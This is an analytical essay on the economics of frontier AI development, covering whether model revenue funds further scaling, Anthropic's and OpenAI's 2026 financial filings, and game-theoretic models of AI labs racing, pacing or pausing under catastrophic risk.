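Good sales news can also lead a company to go ahead with a stage it would otherwise have cancelled. Suppose the company would stop if it expected the next product to add 12 on average. If early sales showed whether the product would add 24 or nothing, the company would continue in the first case, which is half the time. Selling early therefore tests a company's programme in a way that a laboratory with a government grant can put off for years.

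Roberts and Weitzman observe that most real programmes contain both optional stages and stages that a developer must complete to get any benefit. They also apply the mathematics of optional stages to a choice between two projects, such as a coal and a nuclear power station. A planner should consider only the difference in their expected benefits. An AI company could treat relying on sales of its existing model and building the next one as two such projects. Strong sales of the existing model would then favour building the next one only if they suggested that customers would pay considerably more for a better model.

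Sales may reveal little, though, about whether AGI is possible or what it would be worth. Customers who pay for coding help show what that help is worth to them now, so someone who doubts the final goal can go on doubting it while revenue grows.

### Raising money on the strength of current income

Outside funding for research is often expensive because investors know less about a project than its managers do, and lenders cannot easily seize and sell an unproven idea. A firm's income from elsewhere can therefore affect which projects it pursues. In the standard theory of investment, such income should make no difference, because outsiders will fund any good project and the firm should reject a bad one however rich it is.

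Existing income can then change the decision. If a stage is worth 2 but raising the money outside would cost an extra 3, a company without cash should stop, while one that can pay for the stage itself should continue. In this example, existing income changes the decision only when the stage is worth between zero and 3, so it cannot justify a stage worth −4.

Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, tested whether income matters in this way. A 2003 US law extended Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, to prescription drugs taken at home. This raised expected sales most at companies whose drugs for older patients had many years of patent protection left. From a sample of about 270 companies, the researchers compared those that had the same overall share of sales to older people and the same overall patent protection, but differed in whether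 their long patents covered the drugs older people bought. This helped separate the effect of extra income from the effect of a larger market for future drugs.

Companies that stood to gain more from the law started developing more new drugs. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's exposure to the law led to about 11 per cent more drug candidates. The extra candidates included treatments for children, whose market the law had not enlarged. Development began to increase in 2004, two years before the new coverage took full effect, so the companies seem to have responded partly to income they expected.

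These results are evidence that existing income can matter, although listed companies that already had plenty of cash did not respond. Krieger and colleagues think the extra income made other companies less afraid of running short of cash after a failure. If so, more revenue would have little effect of this kind on an AI company with large reserves.

The two drug studies differ on whether companies used the money well. In the Medicare study, the extra drugs had more valuable patents on average, which suggests that a lack of money had been holding back good projects. In the cancer study, the cash-rich start-ups seem to have continued with bad projects. The companies in the Medicare study already had approved drugs to sell, so their managers had less reason to persist with a single project. In both studies, the companies' own money paid for research that might otherwise not have gone ahead.

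Early results can also persuade outsiders to invest. Krieger and colleagues cite Howell (2017), who found that young companies used government grants to show that their ideas worked and then raised venture capital. Sales can help an AI company raise money in the same way, which is consistent with Amodei's remark that a developer with no revenue could not raise funds. But investors need to know what the next model will add, and the last model's revenue is good evidence of that only if customers will value the next improvement as much as they valued the previous one.

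Existing income can also serve as security for a loan. If a company's current product will reliably earn 12, a lender can advance 10 for the next stage and expect repayment even if the stage fails, so the lender doesn't need to believe in the new product. The risk falls on the company's owners, who still lose 4 on average if the stage is a bad one. Lenders may lend even when an important product is in trouble. An earlier version of the study of drug warnings, *Find and Replace* (2019), reports that the affected companies borrowed to pay for their extra research.

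### Testing the argument on a single developer

According to Premise 3 of the argument from revenue, income from existing models pays for the next stage or persuades investors to pay for it. For a developer without rivals, the first part holds if its reserves and its income after running costs cover the cost of that stage. Otherwise, the premise holds only if investors expect the new product or the old one to earn back the money they are asked to add. The premise can hold even if the developer would lose money by continuing.

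Premise 4, that doubts about the final goal no longer end the programme, does not follow, because being able to pay for a stage is not a reason to pay for it. If the people in charge share the doubts and care only about profit, the premise holds when the stage covers its own costs or when profits on later products make up the shortfall. It can also hold if managers still believe in the goal and control enough money to ignore investors who no longer do.

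Between these cases, revenue makes a programme harder to stop, but bad enough news can still stop it. In the three-stage example with no product, the backers needed a prize of at least 60 to pay for stage 2. If success also adds 12 in product income, they need a prize of only 36. They would then continue if they learned that the prize will be 50, but stop if they learned that it will be 30.

A developer also has to pass the test again at every stage. In Amodei's example, the second model earns $2 billion in 2025, and the company spends $10 billion that year on a third. Suppose the second model could earn another $2 billion in 2026 if the company stopped there. To be self-funding, the third model would then have to earn $12 billion that year if it were certain to succeed, and $22 billion if it had a 50 per cent chance. If it earned twice its cost, or $20 billion, as the earlier models did,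 it would need at least a 56 per cent chance of success to be self-funding.

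## What the accounts of frontier AI companies show

A company's accounts show whether its sales cover the costs of serving customers and doing research. They don't directly show whether its next model would pay for itself, because they don't record what the company would have earned without its new models. They may still contain clues about what would happen to sales if the company didn't release its next model.

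Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. A week later, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) updated the figures to the end of September.

### Anthropic's revenue and costs

These are Anthropic's results for the first nine months of 2026, in billions of dollars:

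| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 |

Most of these figures appear in *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, and in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter cost and loss come from subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year totals. Press reports before the amendment put third-quarter revenue slightly lower, at $16.8 billion.

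An operating profit is the revenue left after the costs of running the business, including research. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter. The company then fell back into loss. According to the amendment, the main reasons were that it used $5.0 billion of compute on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones, and recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

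Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing. Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares, so the liability in the accounts grows when the company becomes more valuable, although no cash changes hands. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, blamed computing costs for most of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter, but Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of it to revaluations.

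Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, after using up $2 billion a year earlier. By Mowshowitz's figures, the company has used up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it has raised from investors. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

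### How much of the money goes to research

The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, used the filing to estimate how Anthropic divides its compute spending. Serving paying customers took at most 38 per cent of it in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. At least 73 per cent in that half-year therefore went to research, model development, Anthropic's own use of its models, and free users.

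Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If 27 per cent of this went on serving paying customers, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion to serve them and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, which left it about 85 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for that compute.

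Research is far more expensive. A chart by R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development costs at $9.74 billion for the same six months, more than those of Merck or Eli Lilly. Together, these figures give a rough account of where the money went:

| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 |
| Compute for paying customers | −2.42 |
| Research and development | −9.74 |
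| Everything else | −4.82 |
| Operating loss | −0.69 |

"Everything else" is the remaining costs, which would include sales staff and administration. Revenue covered the cost of serving customers and doing research, and left $4.1 billion, slightly less than these other costs.

Premise 3 of the argument from revenue, that income from existing models pays for the next stage, describes Anthropic fairly well in 2026 but would have been wrong a year earlier. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was only about two thirds of its compute bill, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, revenue was 13 times as high as in the same period of 2025, while compute costs were only about four times as high.

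### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic has signed contracts for far more compute than it uses now. Published totals range from $441 billion to $895 billion, mostly because they include different things. The October filing left the overall total blank, so its first readers calculated their own totals from the contracts.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the November amendment, including short-term deals and leases that have not started |
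| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's rough total from the October filing |
| $630 billion | Seven large infrastructure contracts that Tully found in the October filing |
| $441 billion | The 70 per cent of those seven contracts, by value, that Anthropic cannot cancel |
| $447.5 billion | The part of the $895.4 billion that falls before 2031 |
| $69.8 billion | The part of the $895.4 billion due in the year after 30 September 2026 |

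Of the $441 billion and the $447.5 billion, one is money Anthropic must pay and the other is money it expects to spend by a certain date. Nearly all the $895.4 billion is for compute and infrastructure, and payments run until 2045. Some of the growth since October is real, because Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud service rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would take in $68 billion over the next year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion due under these contracts. Sacra estimates that revenue had already reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October. But the payments rise to an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and Williams concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending.

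Anthropic's customers have promised it much less. At the end of September, it had contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that it had not yet recorded. Most customers pay for what they use and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic's compute commitments also raise the cost of stopping, because it would owe much of the money even if it left the chips idle.

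### OpenAI still depends on investors

OpenAI's sales do not cover its costs. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company had revenue of about $13.1 billion in 2025 and used up about $8 billion in cash, which implies that it spent roughly $21 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so the company spent about as much in that quarter as in all of 2025.

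OpenAI's revenue had almost tripled in a year, but it may since have stopped growing. Fortune (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, December 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, much the same as two months before. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

The two companies' revenues are not strictly comparable. When a customer buys a model through a partner such as a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full sale as its own revenue. Axios explained in October that a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue used the same method, which made it $20 billion higher than OpenAI's usual count. Anthropic's lead in revenue is therefore partly due to its accounting method, though the difference in losses is not.

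A company in OpenAI's position has to persuade investors to pay for the next stage, and flat revenue would make that harder.

### Raising money without a product

Some AI companies have raised billions of dollars before selling anything. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to release no product until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. Reuters reported in September 2024 that the company had raised $1 billion, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it released its first product. According to Sacra, Anthropic also raised $124 million in May 2021 to pay for its initial research, almost two years before it released Claude.

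Amodei's remark that a developer with no revenue could not raise funds is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it may still hold for developers at the frontier. The $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by April 2025 would have paid for about four weeks of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026.

Investors in a company without a product are betting on the company's final goal, or on products that may come much later, and they can still end the work if they lose confidence.

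### Whether each model pays for itself

In Amodei's example, each model earns twice what it cost to train. The filing makes it possible to check this roughly for Anthropic.

Anthropic spent about $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, judging by its nine-month total and the ratio Tully gives for the last quarter. At least 62 per cent of this, or roughly $4.5 billion, went to uses other than serving paying customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's sales brought in $13.9 billion after the cost of customers' compute, about three times that $4.5 billion. This supports Amodei's claim, but the comparison favours the claim because it leaves out researchers' pay and attributes all the income to the 2025 models, even though Anthropic also released new models in early 2026.

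The previous generation of models did less well. In 2025, Anthropic had at least $1.8 billion left from sales after paying for customers' compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts the company's compute spending at $433 million in 2023. Fourfold growth implies about $1.7 billion in 2024, so the $1.8 billion would have roughly covered that year's compute bill, with little left over for staff.

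*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that GPT-5 earned more than it cost to run during its few months as OpenAI's leading model. But this surplus was smaller than what OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the model's release. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 before it could earn back that money.

Whether a model is profitable also depends on which costs are assigned to it. A successful model may have required years of failed experiments, as well as data that later models will also use. If a company counts only the final training run, almost any popular model looks profitable. Epoch AI found that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, which suggests that counting only the final run would leave out most of the cost.

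Even a model that earns three times its cost may not be self-funding, because the company might have earned some of that money without it. If Anthropic would still have taken in $10 billion after the cost of customers' compute without releasing anything new in early 2026, its newer models added only $3.9 billion.

### Anthropic's profit if research stopped

Suppose Anthropic ended all research and development, its sales held steady, and its other costs did not change. Its yearly profit would be its operating result plus what it had been spending on research:

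- *At the pace of the first half of 2026:* −0.69 + 9.74 = $9.05 billion in six months, or about $18 billion a year.
- *At the pace of the third quarter:* −0.57 + 10.74 = $10.17 billion in three months, or about $41 billion a year.

The research cost in the second line is an estimate. It assumes that research spending rose in proportion to compute spending, which was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year and $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone.

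Both results assume that Anthropic could stop paying for the compute its researchers used. If it could not, it would have to earn something from the spare capacity. Gan quotes the filing's description of Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool" and notes that demand has historically exceeded capacity, so Anthropic could probably sell at least some of the spare capacity to customers. But according to the filing, if the company's needs change, it may be left with infrastructure that suits them poorly.

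A profit of $41 billion a year would make Anthropic very successful, but it would not justify the company's valuation. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, $41 billion a year forever is worth $410 billion, and investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. They were paying for growth, so a halt would cost them a good deal even if Anthropic kept all its customers.

OpenAI would gain less from dropping research. Its adjusted costs in the third quarter were $20.9 billion, so dropping research would have made it profitable only if research accounted for more than 52 per cent of those costs. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If research still made up about half of compute spending, and the same share of other costs, OpenAI would have come close to breaking even without it.

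### How quickly an older model loses its income

The weakest part of these estimates is the assumption that sales would hold steady. No leading developer has stopped improving its models while its rivals carried on, so nobody has directly observed the resulting decline in sales. The evidence for it comes from prices, customers' behaviour and one disappointing quarter.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz believes a likely cause of the slowdown was that Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' for a time. Users disliked several versions of Opus, one of Anthropic's main models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions customers' worries about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and claims that people use AI less in the summer. Williams suggests that demand for Anthropic's products may be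 close to saturation. If Anthropic did fall behind its rivals, this slowed its revenue growth but did not immediately reduce its revenue.

Prices are falling too. Lower prices on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 5 per cent of second-quarter revenue. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason. But Gan cites research by Demirer and colleagues (2025) which found that, in the short run, a price cut of 1 per cent raises use by slightly more than 1 per cent. Revenue then does not fall, but the developer has to pay for more computing.

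Many customers can easily switch AI providers. Sacra reports that companies often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few such moves could reduce its revenue substantially.

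Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit what an ageing model can earn. Several companies can run the same open-weight model and compete on price, so another developer can charge much more than they do only while its own model is better. The company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot released the much larger Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American firms now run it on servers in the United States for customers who do not want to send their data abroad.

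Other evidence suggests that a company's income would fall more slowly than its model's ranking. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, but argues that switching stays difficult for longer. Businesses have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test software and comply with regulations, so replacing it takes more than choosing another model. Anthropic's existing customers were also spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. But they were buying newer models by then, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from loyalty to Anthropic and how much from demand for its latest models.

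PitchBook's half-life can serve as a pessimistic guess at how fast income would fall. If Anthropic stopped research, at the third-quarter pace it would have annual revenue of $67.8 billion and costs of $27.1 billion. About $10.7 billion of those costs would be for computing to serve paying customers and would fall with sales, while the other $16.5 billion would stay the same. Anthropic would break even when its revenue fell to about $19.6 billion, 29 per cent of the starting level.

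| Half-life of sales | Time until profit reaches zero | Total profit by then |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11 months | $15 billion |
| 12 months | 22 months | $29 billion |

Anthropic could stay profitable for longer by cutting other costs, but any unavoidable payments for unused compute would make it start losing money sooner. Under these assumptions, a company that stopped developing new models while its competitors continued would have a year or two of good profits and then a shrinking business. That gives it a strong commercial reason to build the next model, even if it expects to gain nothing from AGI.

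Nearly all the pressure on an old model's income comes from competitors' newer or cheaper models. If every developer stopped at once, customers would have no better model to move to, so sales would probably last much longer than the table suggests. Competition between existing models could still push prices down, and open-weight developers could catch up if the halt did not cover them.

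## How competition changes the decision to stop

In the running example, a company earns 12 from its old product whether or not it tries to build a new one that would earn 24. Success therefore adds only 12, and the next stage is worth ½ × 12 − 10 = −4.

Now suppose a rival is about to launch a product that will take all the customers of the company's old product. If the company stops, it earns nothing. The full 24 from its new product therefore counts as incremental revenue, so the stage is worth ½ × 24 − 10 = 2, and the company should continue. It is poorer than before, when it could have stopped and kept 12, but it now has a reason to continue even if it thinks AGI is worthless.

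If the rival takes only some of the customers and the old product would still earn 6, success adds 18 and the stage is worth −1. The company breaks even if the old product would keep 4, a third of its income. A rival can also reduce what the new product earns. If the old product would earn nothing and the new one only 18, the stage is again worth −1. So competition makes a company more willing to continue only if it reduces the old product's income more than the new one's.

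The rival may be making the same calculation. Suppose two companies each have an old product that earns 12, and either product becomes worthless if the other company builds a new one. If a company expects its rival to build, building is worth 2 more than stopping. If it expects the rival to stop, the value of building depends on whose customers the new product would win. A product that replaced only the company's own would add 12, and building would be worth 4 less than stopping, so each company should do whatever it expects the other to do. A product that also took the rival's 12 would add 24, and building would be worth 2 more than stopping, so each company should build regardless. In both cases, the two companies would earn more if neither built.

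### Acting before a rival does

Competition affects both whether and when a company invests. *Preemption* means acting earlier than one would alone, because a rival may act first. In Pindyck's widget example, building the factory at once was worth $300 and waiting a year was worth $386. Suppose a rival may build during that year and leave the firm with nothing. If the chance of that is above about 22 per cent, waiting is worth less than $300 and the firm should build now.

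Competition between two identical firms can reduce the value of waiting to zero. Each wants to move just before the other, so one of them invests as soon as the project is worth slightly more than it costs. In the example from Kort and his colleagues, a firm without rivals should wait until the added revenue is worth about 2.4 times the cost of the next step. A firm that expected to lose everything by coming second would have to invest once that revenue was worth slightly more than the cost.

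Yet *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) shows that rivals sometimes both delay. In its model, two firms can each pay a fixed sum to start research on the same patent, whose value fluctuates. Discovery then comes at a random time, so the firm that starts first may still lose. Once one firm has started, the other has less to gain by waiting, because its rival could win the patent at any moment, so it starts sooner than it otherwise would.

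A firm that moves first gets a head start but also sets off the race. Depending on the figures, one firm may still move early, or both may hold back until the patent is valuable enough to justify a race. Weeds compares firms that hold back to long-distance runners, who stay in a pack for most of the race until one sprints for the finish. Firms that hold back can wait even longer than a firm with no competitor would.

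Frontier AI companies are already racing, so this kind of delay doesn't describe their overall position. It could apply to a large, costly step that none of them has taken yet, if each expected the others to follow immediately.

### Growth of profit against the risk of disaster

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with this exchange and then ask when two firms that care only about profit would stop developing a dangerous technology.

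In the model, both firms develop at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development may cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The *hazard* is the probability of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. For example, a steady hazard of 0.2 a year means an 18 per cent chance of disaster within a year.

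In this model, the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. Once both firms have stopped, they are safe and keep earning money from what they have already built. Stopping therefore means halting frontier scaling while continuing deployment.

Suppose one of two firms has stopped and the other earns a profit of $10 billion a year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that profit is worth $100 billion if it lasts for ever. Another month of development would raise the profit by 2 per cent, adding $2 billion to the firm's value. The month also brings a 1 per cent chance of losing the whole $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion, so the firm should continue. If it earned only $10 million a year, it would gain $2 million and lose $1 million on average, so it should still continue.

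In general, the firm should continue as long as

(1/π) × dπ/dx > λ

Here π is the firm's yearly profit, x is the number of years its technology has been developed, and λ is the hazard. The left-hand side is the proportional growth in profit from another year of scaling. The level of profit cancels out because a more profitable firm has proportionally more to gain from growth and more to lose in a disaster. The interest rate also cancels out.

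High revenue alone is therefore no reason to continue in this model either, and it can even be a reason to stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology lowers the cost of making a product. If the highest price any customer would pay is five times the initial cost, the firms develop the technology for a while. If it is nine times or more, they never start, because their profit margins are already so high that lower costs would raise profits only slightly in proportion.

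Under this rule, a fast-growing company would accept a very high risk of disaster. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. If its profit could keep growing at that quarterly rate solely through better models, the company would stop only if the chance of disaster within a year exceeded about 79 per cent. If growth slowed to 10 per cent a year, it would stop at a chance of about 10 per cent.

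### How far competition can push the technology

The rule covers a firm's decision when its rival has already stopped. For the case where both are still developing, Fudenberg and Koh find lower and upper bounds on how far the more advanced firm will go.

The lower bound is the point at which a monopolist would stop, where a monopolist is a firm whose rival never advanced beyond its starting technology. The last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist, because the model assumes that a stronger rival never reduces a firm's proportional gain from improving its own technology.

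The upper bound is the point at which a firm that is level with its rival would stop if it thought the rival was stopping too. Beyond that point, either firm would stop if it saw the other stop. Each knows this, so neither needs to fear that the other will pull ahead, and both stop.

One of the paper's examples shows how far apart the bounds can be. Each firm's market grows by 30 per cent for every year the firm spends on development, and a firm that gets ahead also takes customers from the other. When the two firms are level, further development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 80 per cent a year, of which 50 percentage points come from the rival's customers. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and rises at a rate of 40 per cent a year.

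| | Years of development | Chance of a disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.5 | 78% |

Competition can add about a year and a half of development and much more danger, but developers still stop eventually. Even the monopolist takes a terrible risk, because it counts only its own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else.

These results hold only if the danger ends when development does. If existing models remained dangerous, a firm would face much of the risk whether it stopped or not. It would continue as long as the growth of its profit exceeded λ′/(r + λ), where r is the interest rate, λ is the hazard, and λ′ is how fast the hazard rises with further development. If the hazard were high but no longer rising, any growth in profit would be enough for the firm to continue, and Fudenberg and Koh describe such firms as having "nothing left to lose".

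They also have not settled what happens if firms can resume development after stopping. A threat to resume could persuade both firms to stop early, but it could also keep a race going beyond the upper bound.

### Slow detection and distrust

Firms that watch each other can stop together, but in practice a company may not know for some time whether its rival has really stopped. Fudenberg and Koh study this with a simple case in which a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate α and its rival's development lowers it at a rate β. They set α at 0.5, β at 0.25, the hazard at 1 and the interest rate at 0.1, all per year. A firm's prospects are then worth the following multiples of its current yearly profit:

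| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both race for ever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, but its rival never finds out and races on | 0.74 |

A firm that stops first risks a fall from 1.18 to 0.74 but may gain much more if its rival notices and stops too. Racing for ever is self-sustaining only if news of the stop takes longer than (λ − α + β)/(rα) on average to reach the rival, and that threshold is 15 years here. With a 15-year average delay, the news has a one-in-sixteen chance of arriving before a disaster, which is just enough to make stopping first worth the risk. If the news arrives sooner on average, both firms eventually stop, although each would like the other to go first and may hold out for a while.

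Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop, and news of a stop takes two years on average. In this example:

- If the chance that the rival is rational is below about 9 per cent, both firms race until disaster strikes.
- If it is between about 9 and 17 per cent, they may race for ever or stop at the same time, but neither will stop first.
- If it is above 17 per cent, a firm can gain by stopping first. When the chance is 50 per cent, two rational firms race for ever in at most about 4 per cent of cases.

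Faster news that a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to stop at the same moment. Each firm may be tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, and the sooner that proof arrives, the less the firm loses by continuing until then. If the chance that a rival is rational is about 8 per cent, a simultaneous stop is possible when news takes more than 2.3 years on average, impossible when it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, and possible again when it takes less than about seven months.

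The percentages are based on a hazard so high that racing firms would survive only a year on average. When disaster is less likely, firms gain less from stopping and need to get news sooner.

### Racing or pacing

Companies can also slow down without stopping. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh published two months later, safety research and institutions steadily raise the level of technology that firms can develop without danger. This safe level rises at speed g, and a firm can develop at a speed of at most 1. *Racing* means developing at that maximum speed, while *pacing* means staying at the safe level as it rises, so frontier scaling continues, but more slowly.

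Suppose both firms start at the safe level. As a multiple of current yearly profit, their prospects are worth

- Pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- Racing together: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

The *effective hazard*, λ, is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual risk, which may rise as the technology moves further beyond the safe level. When both firms advance, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. Racing makes this growth faster, while pacing avoids the hazard. Pacing together pays at least as well if

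λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

If g is 0.5, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Racing adds 10 percentage points to the yearly growth of both firms' profits, so pacing is better for both if the hazard is at least 0.1 a year.

A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more. It loses growth of (1 − g)α, or 0.25 in this case, because its rival's progress still hurts it. Even then, it gains by slowing if the hazard is above 0.25. With an interest rate of 0.25, the possibilities are:

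| Effective hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What the firms may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 6.7 | Race |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 6.7 | Race or pace |
| 0.30 | 2.9 | 6.7 | Pace |

When the hazard is 0.20, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. They can maintain pacing by threatening that if either firm speeds up, both will race from then on.

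Fiercer competition can make a joint slowdown easier. If β were 0.45 instead of 0.3, the hazard at which pacing becomes worthwhile would fall from 0.1 to 0.025, because each firm's progress would mostly take profit from the other and both would lose little by slowing together. Faster safety progress also helps. If g were 0.9 in the original example, pacing would be worthwhile at a hazard of 0.02 or more, because firms would hardly need to slow down.

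By keeping a new model secret, a company can build a lead before its rival can respond. In the example with a hazard of 0.20, firms can sustain pacing as long as they reveal new models within about 5.9 years. But if the hazard is 0.12, only slightly above the minimum, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 11 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research.

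### Deploying at an expected loss

Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger makes firms more cautious. Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a revised version of *The Suicide Region*. In Tan's model, two countries compete to deploy AGI first, and the winner takes nearly everything. If the AGI turns out to be unsafe, both countries suffer the same catastrophe, whichever of them deployed it.

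Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The table shows a country's expected payoff if it deploys first and if its rival deploys first.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each country | Country deploys first | Rival deploys first | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| 5,000 | −930 | −1,000 | 70 |

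The advantage of going first is always 70, because the expected loss from the catastrophe is the same in both columns and cancels out. When the loss from a catastrophe is 500, a country deploys even though it expects to lose 30, because it would lose 100 by coming second. Tan calls the conditions for this the "suicide region". A country would deploy for any prize above 12.5, but would expect to gain only from a prize above 137.5. The suicide region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the second figure rises while the first stays the same.

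Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not launch a first strike can expect peace to continue, so the prospect of a terrible war is a reason to hold back. In his model of AGI, waiting does not protect a country, because its rival deploys instead.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival is certain to deploy if the country waits. Suppose instead that the rival might not deploy, in which case nobody would and both would get 0. If a catastrophe means a loss of 500, the country should wait if it thinks the rival's chance of deploying is below 30 per cent. If the loss is 5,000, it should wait if the chance is below 93 per cent. A worse catastrophe is then a strong reason to wait, unless the country is almost certain that its rival will go ahead.

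Tan accepts that the starting point matters. He cites a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players can both choose safe development and stick to it if the harm from unsafe AGI outweighs the advantage of going first. He argues that their model applies before a race begins, while his applies to a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating.

A player that believes it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. If the country in the example thinks the rival's AGI would have only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, it expects to lose 150 by letting the rival go first. Its advantage from deploying then rises from 70 to 120. In this case, the race speeds up when the possible catastrophe is worse, and if both sides think they are the more careful one, both will hurry.

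### A race without customer income

Tan's countries earn nothing before they deploy AGI, so the race in his model does not depend on early revenue. Neither does the race in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three AI labs start with models that can automate machine learning engineering, and each tries to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that succeeds receives a fixed value, no matter when it succeeds, provided no catastrophe has happened by then. One lab also wins a large commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5. The labs use some of their compute to serve customers, but Gan leaves this income out of what they try to maximise.

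| Case | Months to reach the goal | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all three | 69 | 6% |
| One rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs race | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 15 | 81% |

The common rule sets the pace that gives the three labs the highest total payoff, so they choose 69 months out of self-interest. They would give up 51 months to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy everything they hope to gain.

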